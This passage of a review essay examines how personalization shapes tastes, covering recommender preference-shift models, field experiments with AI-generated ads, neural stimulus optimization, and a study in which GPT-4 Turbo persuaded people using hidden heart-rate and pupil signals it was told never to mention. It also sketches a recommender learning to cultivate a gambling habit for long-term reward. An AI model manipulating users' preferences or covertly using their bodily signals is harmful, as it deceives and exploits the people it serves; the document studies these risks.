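Shopping probably also depends more on individual wants than watching films does. Someone who has just bought a kettle doesn't need another, however popular it is, while a hit series can entertain people with very different tastes. Sun and colleagues' article, *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, reports that without personal data the algorithm concentrated its recommendations on far fewer products, and that niche sellers lost the most. Alibaba had presumably also designed its algorithm around personal data, so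 a home page designed for everyone from the start might have done better.

The 0.37% from the second Netflix study measures a much narrower effect, because both groups had personalized home pages. The 12% is the closest of these figures to the first section's comparison between choosing for each viewer and choosing for everyone, and it means that personalization raises engagement by about 14% over recommending the most popular titles. If engagement rose in proportion to an item's pull, and private appeal varied as much as shared appeal, Netflix's predictions would have to correlate at about 0.54 with people's private tastes to produce that gain. The examples of the kettle and the evening film show how unsafe it is to assume proportionality, but a gain of this size is at least plausible for a real system with a lot of data.

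All these studies measured engagement. Netflix's model lets tastes depend on past viewing, but Zielnicki and colleagues did not try to separate tastes that viewing changed from tastes it only revealed. The 60-day experiment could have tested for a shift in preferences if Netflix had shown both groups the same untailored home page afterwards.

### A rule for how tastes move

The remaining studies directly examine how tastes change, but not in live users. They represent users with equations, computer simulations or, in the last study, old records of real people's choices.

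Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe both a person's taste and an item as a list of numbers of length 1. If *p* is the taste and *q* the item, then *p* · *q* measures how much she likes it. After she has seen it, her taste becomes

*p* + *η*(*p* · *q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1,

where the step size *η* sets how easily tastes move. She moves towards things she likes and away from things she dislikes, and moves further the stronger her reaction is.

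Suppose the first number stands for sailing and the second for cookery, and a viewer's taste starts at (0.8, 0.6). The system shows her a pure sailing video, (1, 0), with a step size of 0.5. Her liking for it is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number, which gives (1.2, 0.6). That list has length √1.8, about 1.34, and dividing by it gives a new taste of about (0.89, 0.45). After five such videos, her taste is about (0.995, 0.10).

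Her interest in cookery has almost disappeared, although nobody showed her anything bad about cookery. This follows from the rescaling, which assumes that liking one thing more means liking others less. Real people may acquire a new interest and keep the old one. The rule also leaves out boredom, which would counteract the shift. Dean and Morgenstern did not estimate the step size from data, and at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same change would take about eight times as many videos.

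In the model, a recommender can get high ratings with very little information about its user, by picking any item she likes even slightly and showing it repeatedly until she likes it a great deal. Content that isn't personalized can also change tastes. Earlier research that Dean and Morgenstern build on applied the same rule to mass media and found that people who all see the same content become polarized, with those slightly in favour at the start coming to love it and those slightly against coming to hate it.

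A system that knows the viewer's taste can also keep it from changing. The sailing fan likes a video at (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly about cookery, exactly as much as the pure sailing one. The two videos pull her taste in different directions, but their combined pull, (0.512, 0.384), points the same way as her original taste, so alternating between them keeps it roughly where it began. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can do this approximately whenever the catalogue is varied enough, and they give conditions under which it can learn what it needs about the person from her reactions.

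### When changing the user pays

In this model, a change in taste can be just a side effect, but a system rewarded over a long period can get more reward by causing one. Suppose a viewer watches for 10 minutes a day when shown cookery videos and only 6 when shown gambling videos. After 20 days of gambling videos, she has acquired the taste and watches them for 30 minutes a day. A system rewarded for today's minutes shows her cookery. Over 100 days, though, cookery totals 1,000 minutes, while gambling totals 20 × 6 + 80 × 30 = 2,520. A system trained to maximize the 100-day total could learn to show her gambling videos without anyone having intended it. A later section covers language models that learned to manipulate some of their users.

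In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed checking a recommender for induced preference shifts before releasing it. They needed a standard for deciding which shifts are a problem, because people's tastes change anyway. They used two reference points, the user's initial taste and the taste she would have developed under random recommendations. The second stands in for how she would have changed on her own.

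Neither a person's tastes nor their alternative history is directly observable. The researchers therefore trained a model on past interactions to predict what users would choose, so that it learned indirectly how tastes respond to recommendations. They could then simulate how users would change under a recommender not yet deployed. To penalize unwanted shifts, they trained the recommender to perform well when judged by the user's current tastes and both reference points at once.

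They tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they knew. The table shows how recommenders trained with the learned model scored with these users.

| Tastes used for scoring | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at that moment | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Her tastes at the start | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Her tastes after random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

Without the penalty, users were satisfied with the recommendations, but only because the recommender had changed their tastes. The recommendations were worse than nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty reduced current satisfaction by 14% and removed most of this conflict. A company that looked only at engagement would have preferred the recommender without the penalty.

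The learned model's estimates were less reliable than the penalty. For the system without the penalty, the model estimated the last score at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the two systems correctly, but a designer who relied on it would have thought the system without the penalty was mildly good for users by that standard, and with real people there would be no true value to check against.

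### Simulated shoppers and generative recommenders

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a whole feedback loop, using language models to simulate the users. An information cocoon is the narrowing range of content a person sees when a system keeps learning from her reactions to its own recommendations.

A generative recommender selects existing items from a catalogue and does not make new content. It represents each item as a short series of codes and recommends an item by producing its codes one after another, much as a language model produces words. A conventional recommender scores the items and picks the one with the highest score.

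Yang and colleagues created 5,000 simulated shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, with interests taken from real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper chose one item from a recommended list. The researchers then added the choices to the data and retrained the recommender. From time to time, a language model rewrote each shopper's profile to reflect recent choices.

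The two generative recommenders generally kept each shopper's recommendations broader than two conventional systems did, and recommendations for different shoppers became similar more slowly. The range of codes they produced could still narrow over the rounds, though it narrowed less in larger models. It narrowed more in systems that built their codes from what people had bought together than in those that used the meaning of item descriptions, possibly because buying patterns favour popular items.

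These results come entirely from simulated shoppers, who had to choose something in every round and so couldn't lose interest and leave. How far their tastes moved also depended on the instructions for rewriting their profiles, which told the language model to keep the original interests as an anchor. The simulation is useful for comparing algorithms under the same conditions, but not for estimating how quickly a human shopper's tastes would narrow. All four systems personalized their recommendations, so there was no shared list to compare them with.

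### Letting an AI agent choose

An AI agent can go further than a recommender and choose on a person's behalf. In *The Basic B*** Effect*, Matz, Horton and Goethals examined how this might affect the range of people's choices. They used data from 1,000 American Facebook users who had shared their profiles with a research app between 2007 and 2012. The data covered 110 followed pages per user, or 110,000 choices in all.

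The researchers arranged 100 pages per person into 50 pairs, and GPT-4o recommended one page from each pair, either as a generic agent with no information about the user or as a personalized agent. The personalized agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a summary of the user's personality and interests that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The researchers compared both agents with a random pick from each pair. About 42 pairs per person remained after they removed invalid answers.

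Both agents favoured popular pages, the generic one more strongly. It made people's choices 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks did, compared with 0.08 for the personalized agent. The personalized agent narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. It also slightly reduced the variety of personality types associated with the chosen pages, while the generic agent increased it. In the terms of the first section, the generic agent relied on shared appeal and made people more alike, while the personalized agent relied more on private appeal and moved each person towards a simpler version of their own tastes.

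All these differences are small, and random picking is an odd substitute for a human decision. On average it preserves the mix of a person's existing pages, so almost any consistent preference would make their choices look narrower by comparison. The users might have narrowed their choices just as much if they had chosen between the pairs themselves. They also never saw what the agents picked, so the study can't show whether their tastes would have shifted to match.

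## Generated advertisements in field experiments

Netflix can recommend only existing shows and films, but an advertiser with a generative model can make a new ad for each customer, or make hundreds of versions of one ad and keep whichever gets the most clicks. Researchers have tested both methods on real customers but have rarely combined them in the same experiment. Most of these experiments report the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click.

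### A spokesperson who knows the customer's name

Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, tested personalized video ads with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned 21,328 people on the retailer's customer list to one of three WhatsApp ads. In the first, a video, a digital double of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and gave a message based on her past purchases. A buyer of dishwashing liquid, for instance, heard about a new range of cleaner sheets. The second was a personalized image with text, and the third was a generic video. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?*, the retailer's marketers controlled what the double said, and AI only produced the videos.

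The click-through rate for personalized videos was 6.5 percentage points higher than for the generic video and 9.4 points higher than for personalized images. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* gives these gains as 6.5% and 9.4%, but Kapoor and Kumar's abstract specifies "six to nine percentage points". If 10% of people clicked on the generic video, a gain of 6.5 points would mean that 16.5% clicked on the personalized one, while a gain of 6.5% would mean only 10.65%.

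By subtraction, the generic video beat the personalized image by 2.9 points, so the video format, which can appeal to everyone, mattered at least as much as tailoring. The experiment had no fourth group that received a generic image, so it is unknown whether tailoring would have helped images too.

The generic video gave everyone the same brand message, while the personalized ones could point to a particular product. The retailer could have advertised that product to everybody, so the videos differed in more than their fit to the customer. The retailer also did not first test several generic videos to find a strong one. Each person saw only one ad, and hearing a brand ambassador say one's name is probably more striking the first time than the tenth. Kapoor and Kumar warn that the effect may fade as such videos become common.

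### Ads for women, men, the young and the old

In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) found no significant gain from tailoring ads to age or sex. They had three language models write ads for newspaper articles, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. Some ads adapted their tone to the group, some added a theme such as nostalgia for older readers, and some emphasized the parts of the article most likely to interest the group. They then ran the best ads for one travel article on Meta's platforms in the UK. People in each group could see one of five versions: the three kinds of tailored ad, an ad written for a broad audience, or the picture with no text.

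Between 13% and 27% of viewers interacted with each ad, for example by liking or sharing it. None of the three kinds of tailoring made a significant difference overall, but adapting the tone reduced engagement among older adults. In a separate survey, men, women and young adults most often chose the broad ad as the most appealing.

Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. In the four groups combined, about 22.0% of people engaged with the tailored ads and 20.6% with the broad ones. That is a relative gain of 7%, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 2% loss to a 16% gain.

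The picture without text also got 20.6%. If removing the text made no difference, changing its wording was unlikely to make much. Testing only one article is a serious drawback here, because an attractive travel photograph may explain the whole result, while the words might matter more in an ad for insurance.

Another problem is that although Meta's testing tool gives each version of an ad a separate audience, Meta's algorithm still shows the ad to the people in that audience it predicts will engage. Eckles and colleagues pointed out the same problem in a 2017 study of personality-matched ads.

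El Fraihi and colleagues measured how much wording affects who sees an ad. When they set no target audience, 63% of the people who saw the ad without text were men. Adapting the tone to women reduced this to 54%. But with two of the three kinds of ad for older adults, their share of the audience fell from 14% to 8%. Because the wording changed who saw the ads, the main experiment shows what an advertiser could expect from running such ads on Meta, but it doesn't isolate how the wording affects a given reader.

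Part of the difference in results may be due to the data used for personalization. The retailer's videos used purchase histories, which help predict what a customer might buy next, while age and sex are weak predictors of who wants to read a travel article. Purchase histories also gave the retailer something specific to say, so it didn't have to rely on a language model's guesses about a whole group.

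A system with more data about its users may still write for groups rather than individuals. *HLLM-Creator* (2025) describes personalized titles for search ads on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The system divides users into 256 groups and writes titles in advance for the few groups it predicts each ad will suit best, because a language model is too slow to write one for each user in real time.

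### An ad writer trained on everyone's clicks

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, tested feedback without personalization. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on an ad's text, and they can run up to five of them. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of two texts would get the higher click-through rate, using past ads in which the text had varied while the picture and the targeting had stayed the same. They then trained the writing model, AdLlama, to produce texts that the reward model scored highly. They penalized outputs that differed too much from the model's original output, and they also penalized length because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

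For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 American advertisers used either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Both were based on the same small model, Llama 2. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher in relative terms (*P* = 0.03).

Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations than the other group. Because Meta's system favours the variations that perform best, part of the gain may come from having more to choose from. But both groups had an AI writer, so the difference is due to training on clicks, whether because the texts were better or because advertisers accepted more of them. The reward model was trained to predict what people in general click on, which makes AdLlama an early example of the direct optimization for shared appeal that would follow from Karpathy's argument.

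### Choosing among fifty emails

In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used past experiments at Meta to decide which new texts to test. In their main experiment, they measured how many of the 5.1 million recipients of a promotional email opened it. People usually decide whether to open an email before they read it, so the result probably depends mostly on the subject line and whatever else the inbox shows.

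The system uses a small language model, the ranker, trained on the advertiser's earlier experiments to predict which of two texts people will respond to more. A general-purpose language model writes five variants of an email written by a person, and the ranker orders them. Using this ranking, the general-purpose model critiques what separates the best from the worst, then writes five new variants. The ranker orders all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer. Lee and colleagues repeated this process until they had 40 emails to test alongside ten written by people. If each of the 40 came from its own run, the system generated at least 400 candidates.

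They used only one round of refinement because further rounds began to exploit the ranker's mistakes. In a preliminary study, they checked the refined texts with a second ranker trained on different experiments. Its scores showed a clear improvement after one round, but more than half of that improvement had disappeared after three.

For the live test, Lee and colleagues used Thompson sampling, a method that sends likely winners to more people while the test is still running. They divided the first of three batches of recipients equally among the 50 emails, then used the results to calculate each email's probability of being the best and divided the next batch according to those probabilities. An email with a 30% chance of being the best went to 30% of the recipients, and an email that was clearly failing went to almost nobody. In simulations based on the results, this method was no better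 than equal division at finding a winner, but it sent far fewer weak emails.

The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one, but the ranker had put it 19th. The email the ranker put first finished 43rd out of 50, below the average human email, and none of the ranker's top ten beat the best human email. Lee and colleagues emphasize that the ranker's top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human one. But 30 emails drawn at random from the 50 would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time.

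The ranker was therefore of little use in choosing among the finalists. It may have been more useful earlier, when it rejected most of the candidates, but the live test can't show whether it was, because Lee and colleagues didn't send the rejected candidates to anyone.

### Forty entries against ten

The AI had four times as many chances to produce the best email. On average, the best of 40 random draws from a normal distribution is about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is about 1.54 above. An AI email would therefore probably have won even if the language model wrote no better than people do. Lee and colleagues don't correct for this.

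The rankings look like what chance would produce. The top six emails were all AI-refined, which would happen 24% of the time if AI refinement made no difference. Eight of the top ten were AI-refined, the same proportion as in the whole set. Lee and colleagues also tested a push notification, with ten AI versions and three human ones, and a second email, with 25 AI versions and seven human ones. The best AI versions won by 46.7% and 36.2% respectively. AI versions again outnumbered human ones, and if the two were equally good, an AI version would have won all three tests about half the time.

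The size of the gap is harder to explain by the number of entries. Suppose all the emails came from one normal distribution of open rates, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of the average. The best of 40 would be expected to beat the best of ten by about 8%, or by about 13% if the standard deviation were twice as large. The expected gap can't exceed about 40% however large the standard deviation is, because the best of 40 is expected to be 2.16 standard deviations above the average and the best of ten 1.54. Measurement error is probably also small, because each email in the first batch went to roughly 34,000 people, if the batches were equal.

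The simulation figures imply that the best human email did only about 2% better than the average human one. The ten people's emails therefore performed about equally well, while a few of the AI emails did far better than all the others. Most AI emails were unremarkable, since only 22 of the 50 emails in the test beat the human average. The language model's emails seem to have varied more in performance than people's did, which makes it more valuable to generate many of them.

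To find out what caused this, Lee and colleagues could have asked people for 40 emails, or had the language model write 40 without help from the ranker. The experiment supports using the whole procedure, including its greater number of attempts, over running the best of ten human emails. Writing 40 emails cheaply is an advantage for an advertiser, but the 45.1% doesn't measure how much better AI writes or how much the system gained from past feedback.

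### Personality and general persuasion

One-to-one comparisons reduce this imbalance. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of advertisements for an invented phone. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote one-line ads for people high in openness to new experiences and for people high in neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and negative emotions. Participants rated one ad, then chose among two AI ads and two human-written ads. The AI ads got 51.1% of the 400 participants' choices, a statistical tie with the human-written ads.

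Matching an ad to personality helped only for openness. People high in openness rated the AI's openness ad 4.14 out of 5, while others rated it 3.71. People high in neuroticism rated the ads meant for them slightly lower than others did, though the difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, regardless of personality, the two openness ads received 58% of choices, so they may simply have appealed to more people.

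The second study used ads based on general principles of persuasion, such as expert authority or a product's popularity, rather than on personality. Each of 800 participants chose between a human-made ad and an AI-generated one, and 59.1% preferred the AI-generated ad. That share was highest for appeals to authority, at 63.0%, and the AI-generated ads had no advantage for limited-time offers.

Meguellati and colleagues never directly compared personalized ads with generally persuasive ones, so these results don't show that general persuasion works better. The second study also used much newer language models and added AI-generated pictures, either of which could explain the improvement. One of the researchers selected each AI ad from the outputs of three models, so there was again more than one attempt at each one. Participants were paid to say which ad they liked and had nothing to buy,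 so their choices are weaker evidence than clicks from people who didn't know they were in an experiment.

### Generated pictures and the cost of a label

A live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company separated the effect of feedback from that of generation more clearly. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes the experiment, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura. Their system looked for background images that drew clicks and suited the brand, using active learning, which means choosing each test by how much the system could learn from it. Its images had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's images and 0.78% for images from an AI optimized only for looks. Both AI systems generated images, but the first had a click-through rate about a quarter higher, which suggests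 that learning from clicks added something that generation alone did not.

Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's images got 3.38%, and the company's new human-designed campaign got 3.24%. The AI's lead over human designers shrank from 51% to 4%. The first comparison may have been unusually favourable to the AI, but the smaller lead doesn't show that its images had lost their appeal, because the human ads were new and the season was different.

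Anindya Ghose and three colleagues compared ads by human experts, AI-edited versions of those ads, and ads that AI generated from scratch in an experiment on Google's display network. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully generated ads raised click-through rates by up to 19%, while editing human ads brought no significant gain. One explanation is that an AI given a finished design can't change its composition or perspective, so it has far fewer possibilities to search. People also found the edited pictures less realistic.

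The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that ads labelled as made or edited by AI had a click-through rate about 31.5% lower than unlabelled human ads. If the labelled ads would otherwise have had the full 19% advantage, the label reduced their clicks by about 42%. In the researchers' experiments, people also rated identical images lower when they knew AI had created them. The picture's features therefore don't fully determine its appeal. Unlike the chicks that pecked at Tinbergen's rod, viewers can be told where the picture came from, and that information can outweigh the whole gain from generating it.

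Looking artificial may have a similar effect. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026) compared 4,633 "sibling ads" that the same advertisers had launched under the same conditions, some with AI-generated pictures and some with human-made ones. The AI pictures got more clicks only if they didn't look AI-generated. The advertising company Taboola announced a study that found click-through rates of 0.76% for AI ads and 0.65% for human ones (The Hans India, *Harvard-backed study of 500 million ad impressions*). The rates were about equal after the researchers controlled for other differences.

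### Testing as the bottleneck

Production costs used to limit what advertisers could do, especially with video. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy roughly estimates that hiring a celebrity and building a digital double costs about $120,000, after which each personalized video costs about a dollar. Having the celebrity record each message would cost about $120 a video. When a retailer already knows what to say to each customer, as Kapoor and Kumar's partner did, lower production costs are enough to make a new kind of campaign possible.

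Finding out which ad works best is now usually harder than writing the ads. A language model can write hundreds of emails in an afternoon, but Lee and colleagues could test only 50, and their ranker couldn't reliably identify the best of those 50. In their simulations, testing the ranker's top ten AI emails never found one that beat the best human email, while testing its top 30 almost always did. Better predictions would reduce the need to test so many emails. Generating more candidates would help less, because testing each one uses up recipients.

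This shortage of feedback is much worse for personalization. To reliably distinguish an ad that 1% of people click on from one that 1.5% click on, an advertiser needs to show each about 7,700 times. A big platform can do that quickly, but one person will never see that many ads for the same product. Advertisers can therefore learn what appeals to many people more easily than what appeals to one person. None of these experiments compared an ad that had won a large test with ads refined on each person's own reactions.

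None of the experiments tested for a preference shift by comparing what customers chose after the ads had stopped. Lee and colleagues do not report purchases, and Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a proxy because purchases are too rare to train on.

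## Content adjusted to one person's brain and body signals

An advertiser rarely gets enough reactions from one customer to refine an ad for that person alone. In a laboratory, researchers can show one subject thousands of images in an afternoon and measure each response. These experiments come closest to producing a stimulus optimized for one individual.

In closed-loop synthesis, a generator makes a batch of images, a sensor records the response to each, and a program makes the next batch by varying the images that scored best. Unlike Tinbergen, a researcher using this method doesn't have to guess which features to exaggerate.

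### Images evolved for neurons in monkeys

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, applied the method to neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain that responds to complex shapes such as faces. Their generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The first 40 pictures were random grey textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted how often the neuron fired. A program kept the ten lists whose pictures made the neuron fire most, then mixed and slightly altered them to make 30 new ones. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds over one to three hours, producing up to about 7,500 different pictures. The process is the same as the prompt search described earlier, except that it changes numbers rather than prompts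 and measures a neuron's response rather than an audience's.

In nearly all of the 46 experiments, on six monkeys, the generated pictures became more effective over the rounds. The researchers also showed the neurons natural images, such as photographs of faces and places. The best generated picture drew a significantly stronger response than the best natural image in 24 experiments and a significantly weaker response in one, with no clear difference in the other 21. One of the few neurons that preferred natural images responded most to photographs of an animal-care worker in the mask and gown that the monkey saw every day.

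The program tried thousands of generated pictures, while the sets of natural images held 2,550 at most, which gave the generated pictures an advantage. But a test on an artificial neural network suggests that the number of attempts wasn't the main reason they did better. In that test, most of the evolved pictures scored higher than any of 1.4 million photographs. For a unit trained to recognize honeycomb, the evolved picture scored about 1.4 times as high as the best photograph. A search guided by feedback can therefore beat a very large catalogue, at least when the target always responds the same way to the same picture.

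Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a gradient instead of trial and error. They showed monkeys ordinary images and trained a model to predict the responses of neurons in V4, an earlier visual area. An early account of the work, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis* (2018), says they started from random pixels and changed them in 700 steps, each in the direction that raised the predicted response. Karpathy's proposal for video would use the same method, with viewing time in place of a neuron's firing rate.

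MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the neurons were on average about 40% more active when the monkeys saw these images than when they saw natural ones. The model was about 54% accurate on the images it had helped to create, compared with nearly 90% on natural images. A reward model for video would also be less reliable on videos it had helped to create. The model's errors reduced the gain in neural activity without removing it, but a neuron in V4 is a far simpler target than a person deciding whether to keep watching.

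Extreme images may also lose some of their effect when they are displayed differently. Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated three generated and three natural pictures, and the ranking of the pictures by how strongly neurons responded changed more for the generated ones. If the same is true of generated videos, one tuned closely to a viewer while she watches on her phone might lose some of its advantage on her television.

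In further experiments, Ponce and colleagues scored pictures by the average response of up to 32 recording sites in a single monkey. Responses rose at 61% of the individual sites in one animal, 93% in another and 99.5% in a third. This suggests that coarse signals combining many neurons can guide the search too. That matters for research on people because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in a human brain.

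### Personal and group models of the human brain

*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) compares images optimized for one person with images optimized for a group, a comparison the monkey experiments lack. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity slowly and indirectly through changes in blood oxygen.

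The researchers started with existing brain scans of eight people who had each seen at least 9,000 photographs. They used the scans to build a model of each person's responses and averaged the eight models into a group model. They then used the group model to pick photographs from a pool of 72,000 and to steer an image generator, aiming each time for the strongest response from a brain region that specializes in faces, bodies or written words.

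Six new participants viewed the generated images and the photographs selected from a large catalogue while in a scanner. Images meant to produce a strong response produced stronger responses than images meant to produce an average one. But the generated images didn't produce stronger responses than the selected photographs in the targeted face and body regions, and they produced weaker ones in the word region, probably because the generator couldn't write legible text.

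For a second session, Gu and colleagues built a personal model for each of the six new participants. Each was a mix of the eight original people's models, weighted to fit how the new participant had responded to the first session's 480 images. The researchers used these models to make new images for the same face region. Each participant then saw images made for them, for the other participants and for the group. The table shows how much more active five face regions were when participants saw the images made for them, in units of normalized activity. The regions are ordered from the earliest stage of processing to the latest.

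| Face region | Own images compared with the group's | Own images compared with other people's |
|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fusiform face area 1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Fusiform face area 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 (significant) |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.21 (significant) | 0.18 (significant) |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | 0.13 (significant) |

Personalization had no detectable effect in the region it was meant for, but it helped in later regions. Gu and colleagues suggest that people's brains may respond alike to the basic layout of a face but differ more in recognizing who it is. That would fit the pattern in the first section, where people's tastes are most similar when nearly everyone shares the underlying response. However, their test for a steady increase in the benefit from earlier to later regions was not significant.

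The comparison with other people's images is more favourable to personalization, but it has the same weakness as the comparisons with mismatched political messages. Only one region showed a gain over the group's images that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants had already seen the group's images in the first session, while their own were new. Brains often respond less to a repeated picture, so novelty may explain part of that gain. Among the photographs, those selected for the individual produced no gain in any region, and the group's choices did better in one region.

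Participants' brains responded differently to the same images, despite the weak result. Two people's responses correlated at between 0 and 0.35, and in most cases one person's responses to repeated showings agreed better than that. Modeling a person as a mix of eight other people can capture only some of these differences. The researchers also made all the images between sessions. Adjusting them while a person lay in the scanner would be difficult, because fMRI is slow and noisy.

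### Faces generated from brain waves

A face can activate a face region of the brain even if the person doesn't like it. In *Brain-computer interface for generating personally attractive images*, Spapé, Davis and colleagues (2021) aimed directly at personal taste. They showed 30 volunteers generated faces and recorded electrical activity from the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). A program used the responses to estimate which features each person found attractive, and the generator made new faces to match. The volunteers then judged these faces among matched control images, without knowing which were which. Wells reports that the system was 83% accurate in *Why A.I. knows who you find attractive better than you do*.

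Members of the same team had already used brain signals to steer a generator towards what a person had in mind, in *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories* (Kangassalo, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2020). That line of work targeted simple features such as hair colour. Spapé points out in HIIT's *Beauty is in the brain of the beholder* that people mostly agree on who is blond. The team turned to attractiveness because people disagree about it.

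People still partly agree about which faces are attractive. In Hönekopp's experiments, roughly half of the stable variation in ratings of faces was shared among raters. A program that had only learned to make conventionally good-looking faces would therefore please most volunteers, so an accuracy figure can't show how much of the success came from matching each volunteer's own taste. A better test would have each volunteer compare the face made from their own brain signals with the face that appealed most to all 30 volunteers as a group.

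The volunteers could also have given their answers by pressing a button instead of having their brain signals read. EEG would add something new if it detected preferences that people can't or won't report, or if it recorded reactions faster than people can rate pictures.

### A chatbot with hidden access to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave a chatbot live signals from the person it was trying to persuade. Each of 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions the participant had chosen from a list, on subjects such as education and social media.

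In two of the conversations, after each of the participant's turns, the model received a summary of how much their heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with their resting averages. The researchers told it to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through, so they had one conversation of each kind before they knew and one of each kind afterwards.

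Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. The effect on their opinions was smaller. Across all conversations, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards it at all in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

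After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could be chance, while its effect on opinions did not detectably change. The announcement always came at the midpoint, so the drop in rated persuasiveness may be due to the order of the conversations instead. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a change in the effect on opinions. One participant who kept their original view still called the chatbot's points "quite valid".

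It is unclear whether the signals gave the model accurate information about the person. In a preliminary test, four judges compared replies that GPT-4 Turbo wrote with and without the signals and the instruction to use them. They recognized adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The signals therefore changed what the model wrote, but another person's signals might have changed it just as much. Wei and colleagues could have tested this by secretly giving the model a different participant's signals.

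The model also became more assertive. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't, and the conversations were slightly shorter. If the assertive style caused the persuasion, a company could give every user the same style without any sensors.

Other recent systems use similar signals to help people. According to Wei and colleagues, a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues combines skin conductance with mouse movements to decide when an AI should offer help with a survey. Researchers in 2025 used wearable devices to trigger support for stress and to tailor advice on sleep. People using such systems generally want the help, so the response the system aims for is more likely to be useful to them.

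### From a momentary response to a lasting preference

A strong response in the brain is several steps away from a change in preference. Early visual areas detect features, and very different things can share a feature. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. People might not choose to look at an image that drives such a neuron to its limit. The monkeys in Bashivan's experiments got water for keeping their gaze still, so their looking isn't evidence that they liked the pictures.

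Liking an image is closer to a preference, but it can also be brief, and a preference shift has to outlast the content. Responses tend to weaken with repetition, and in some of Ponce's experiments the neurons responded slightly less to the natural images as a session went on. DiCarlo's team hopes that image synthesis could one day help treat depression by reaching brain areas involved in emotion. Such a treatment would also need lasting effects, which their experiment did not test.

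Spapé's faces would suit such a test. One group of volunteers could spend 20 minutes a day for two weeks looking at faces made from their own brain responses, while a second group looked at faces made from other people's. A month later, both groups would choose among the same ordinary photographs. People often come to like what they have seen many times, so both groups might prefer photographs that resemble the faces they were shown. The effect of tailoring would be how much more the first group's preferences shifted in that direction than the second group's.

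### Pauses and replays in place of sensors

The search needs only a score for each item. Pauses, replays and swipes can provide one, but collecting scores this way is slow. Ponce's program could test about 7,500 pictures on a monkey within three hours. A viewer watching 20-second videos for three hours a day would need two weeks to get through as many, and by then she may have grown bored with the whole style.

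Ordinary signals, such as pauses and replays, are also weaker, but an app can collect many of them. Suppose a sensor reading correlates at 0.3 with how much a viewer really likes a type of video, and a pause correlates at only 0.1. If the errors are independent, the average of ten pauses is about as informative as one sensor reading. But some errors repeat, and averaging doesn't remove them. People may replay a video because they enjoyed it or because they couldn't follow it, so a system that rewarded replays could learn to make confusing videos. Heart rate has the same problem, since it can rise with interest, annoyance or the effort of speaking.

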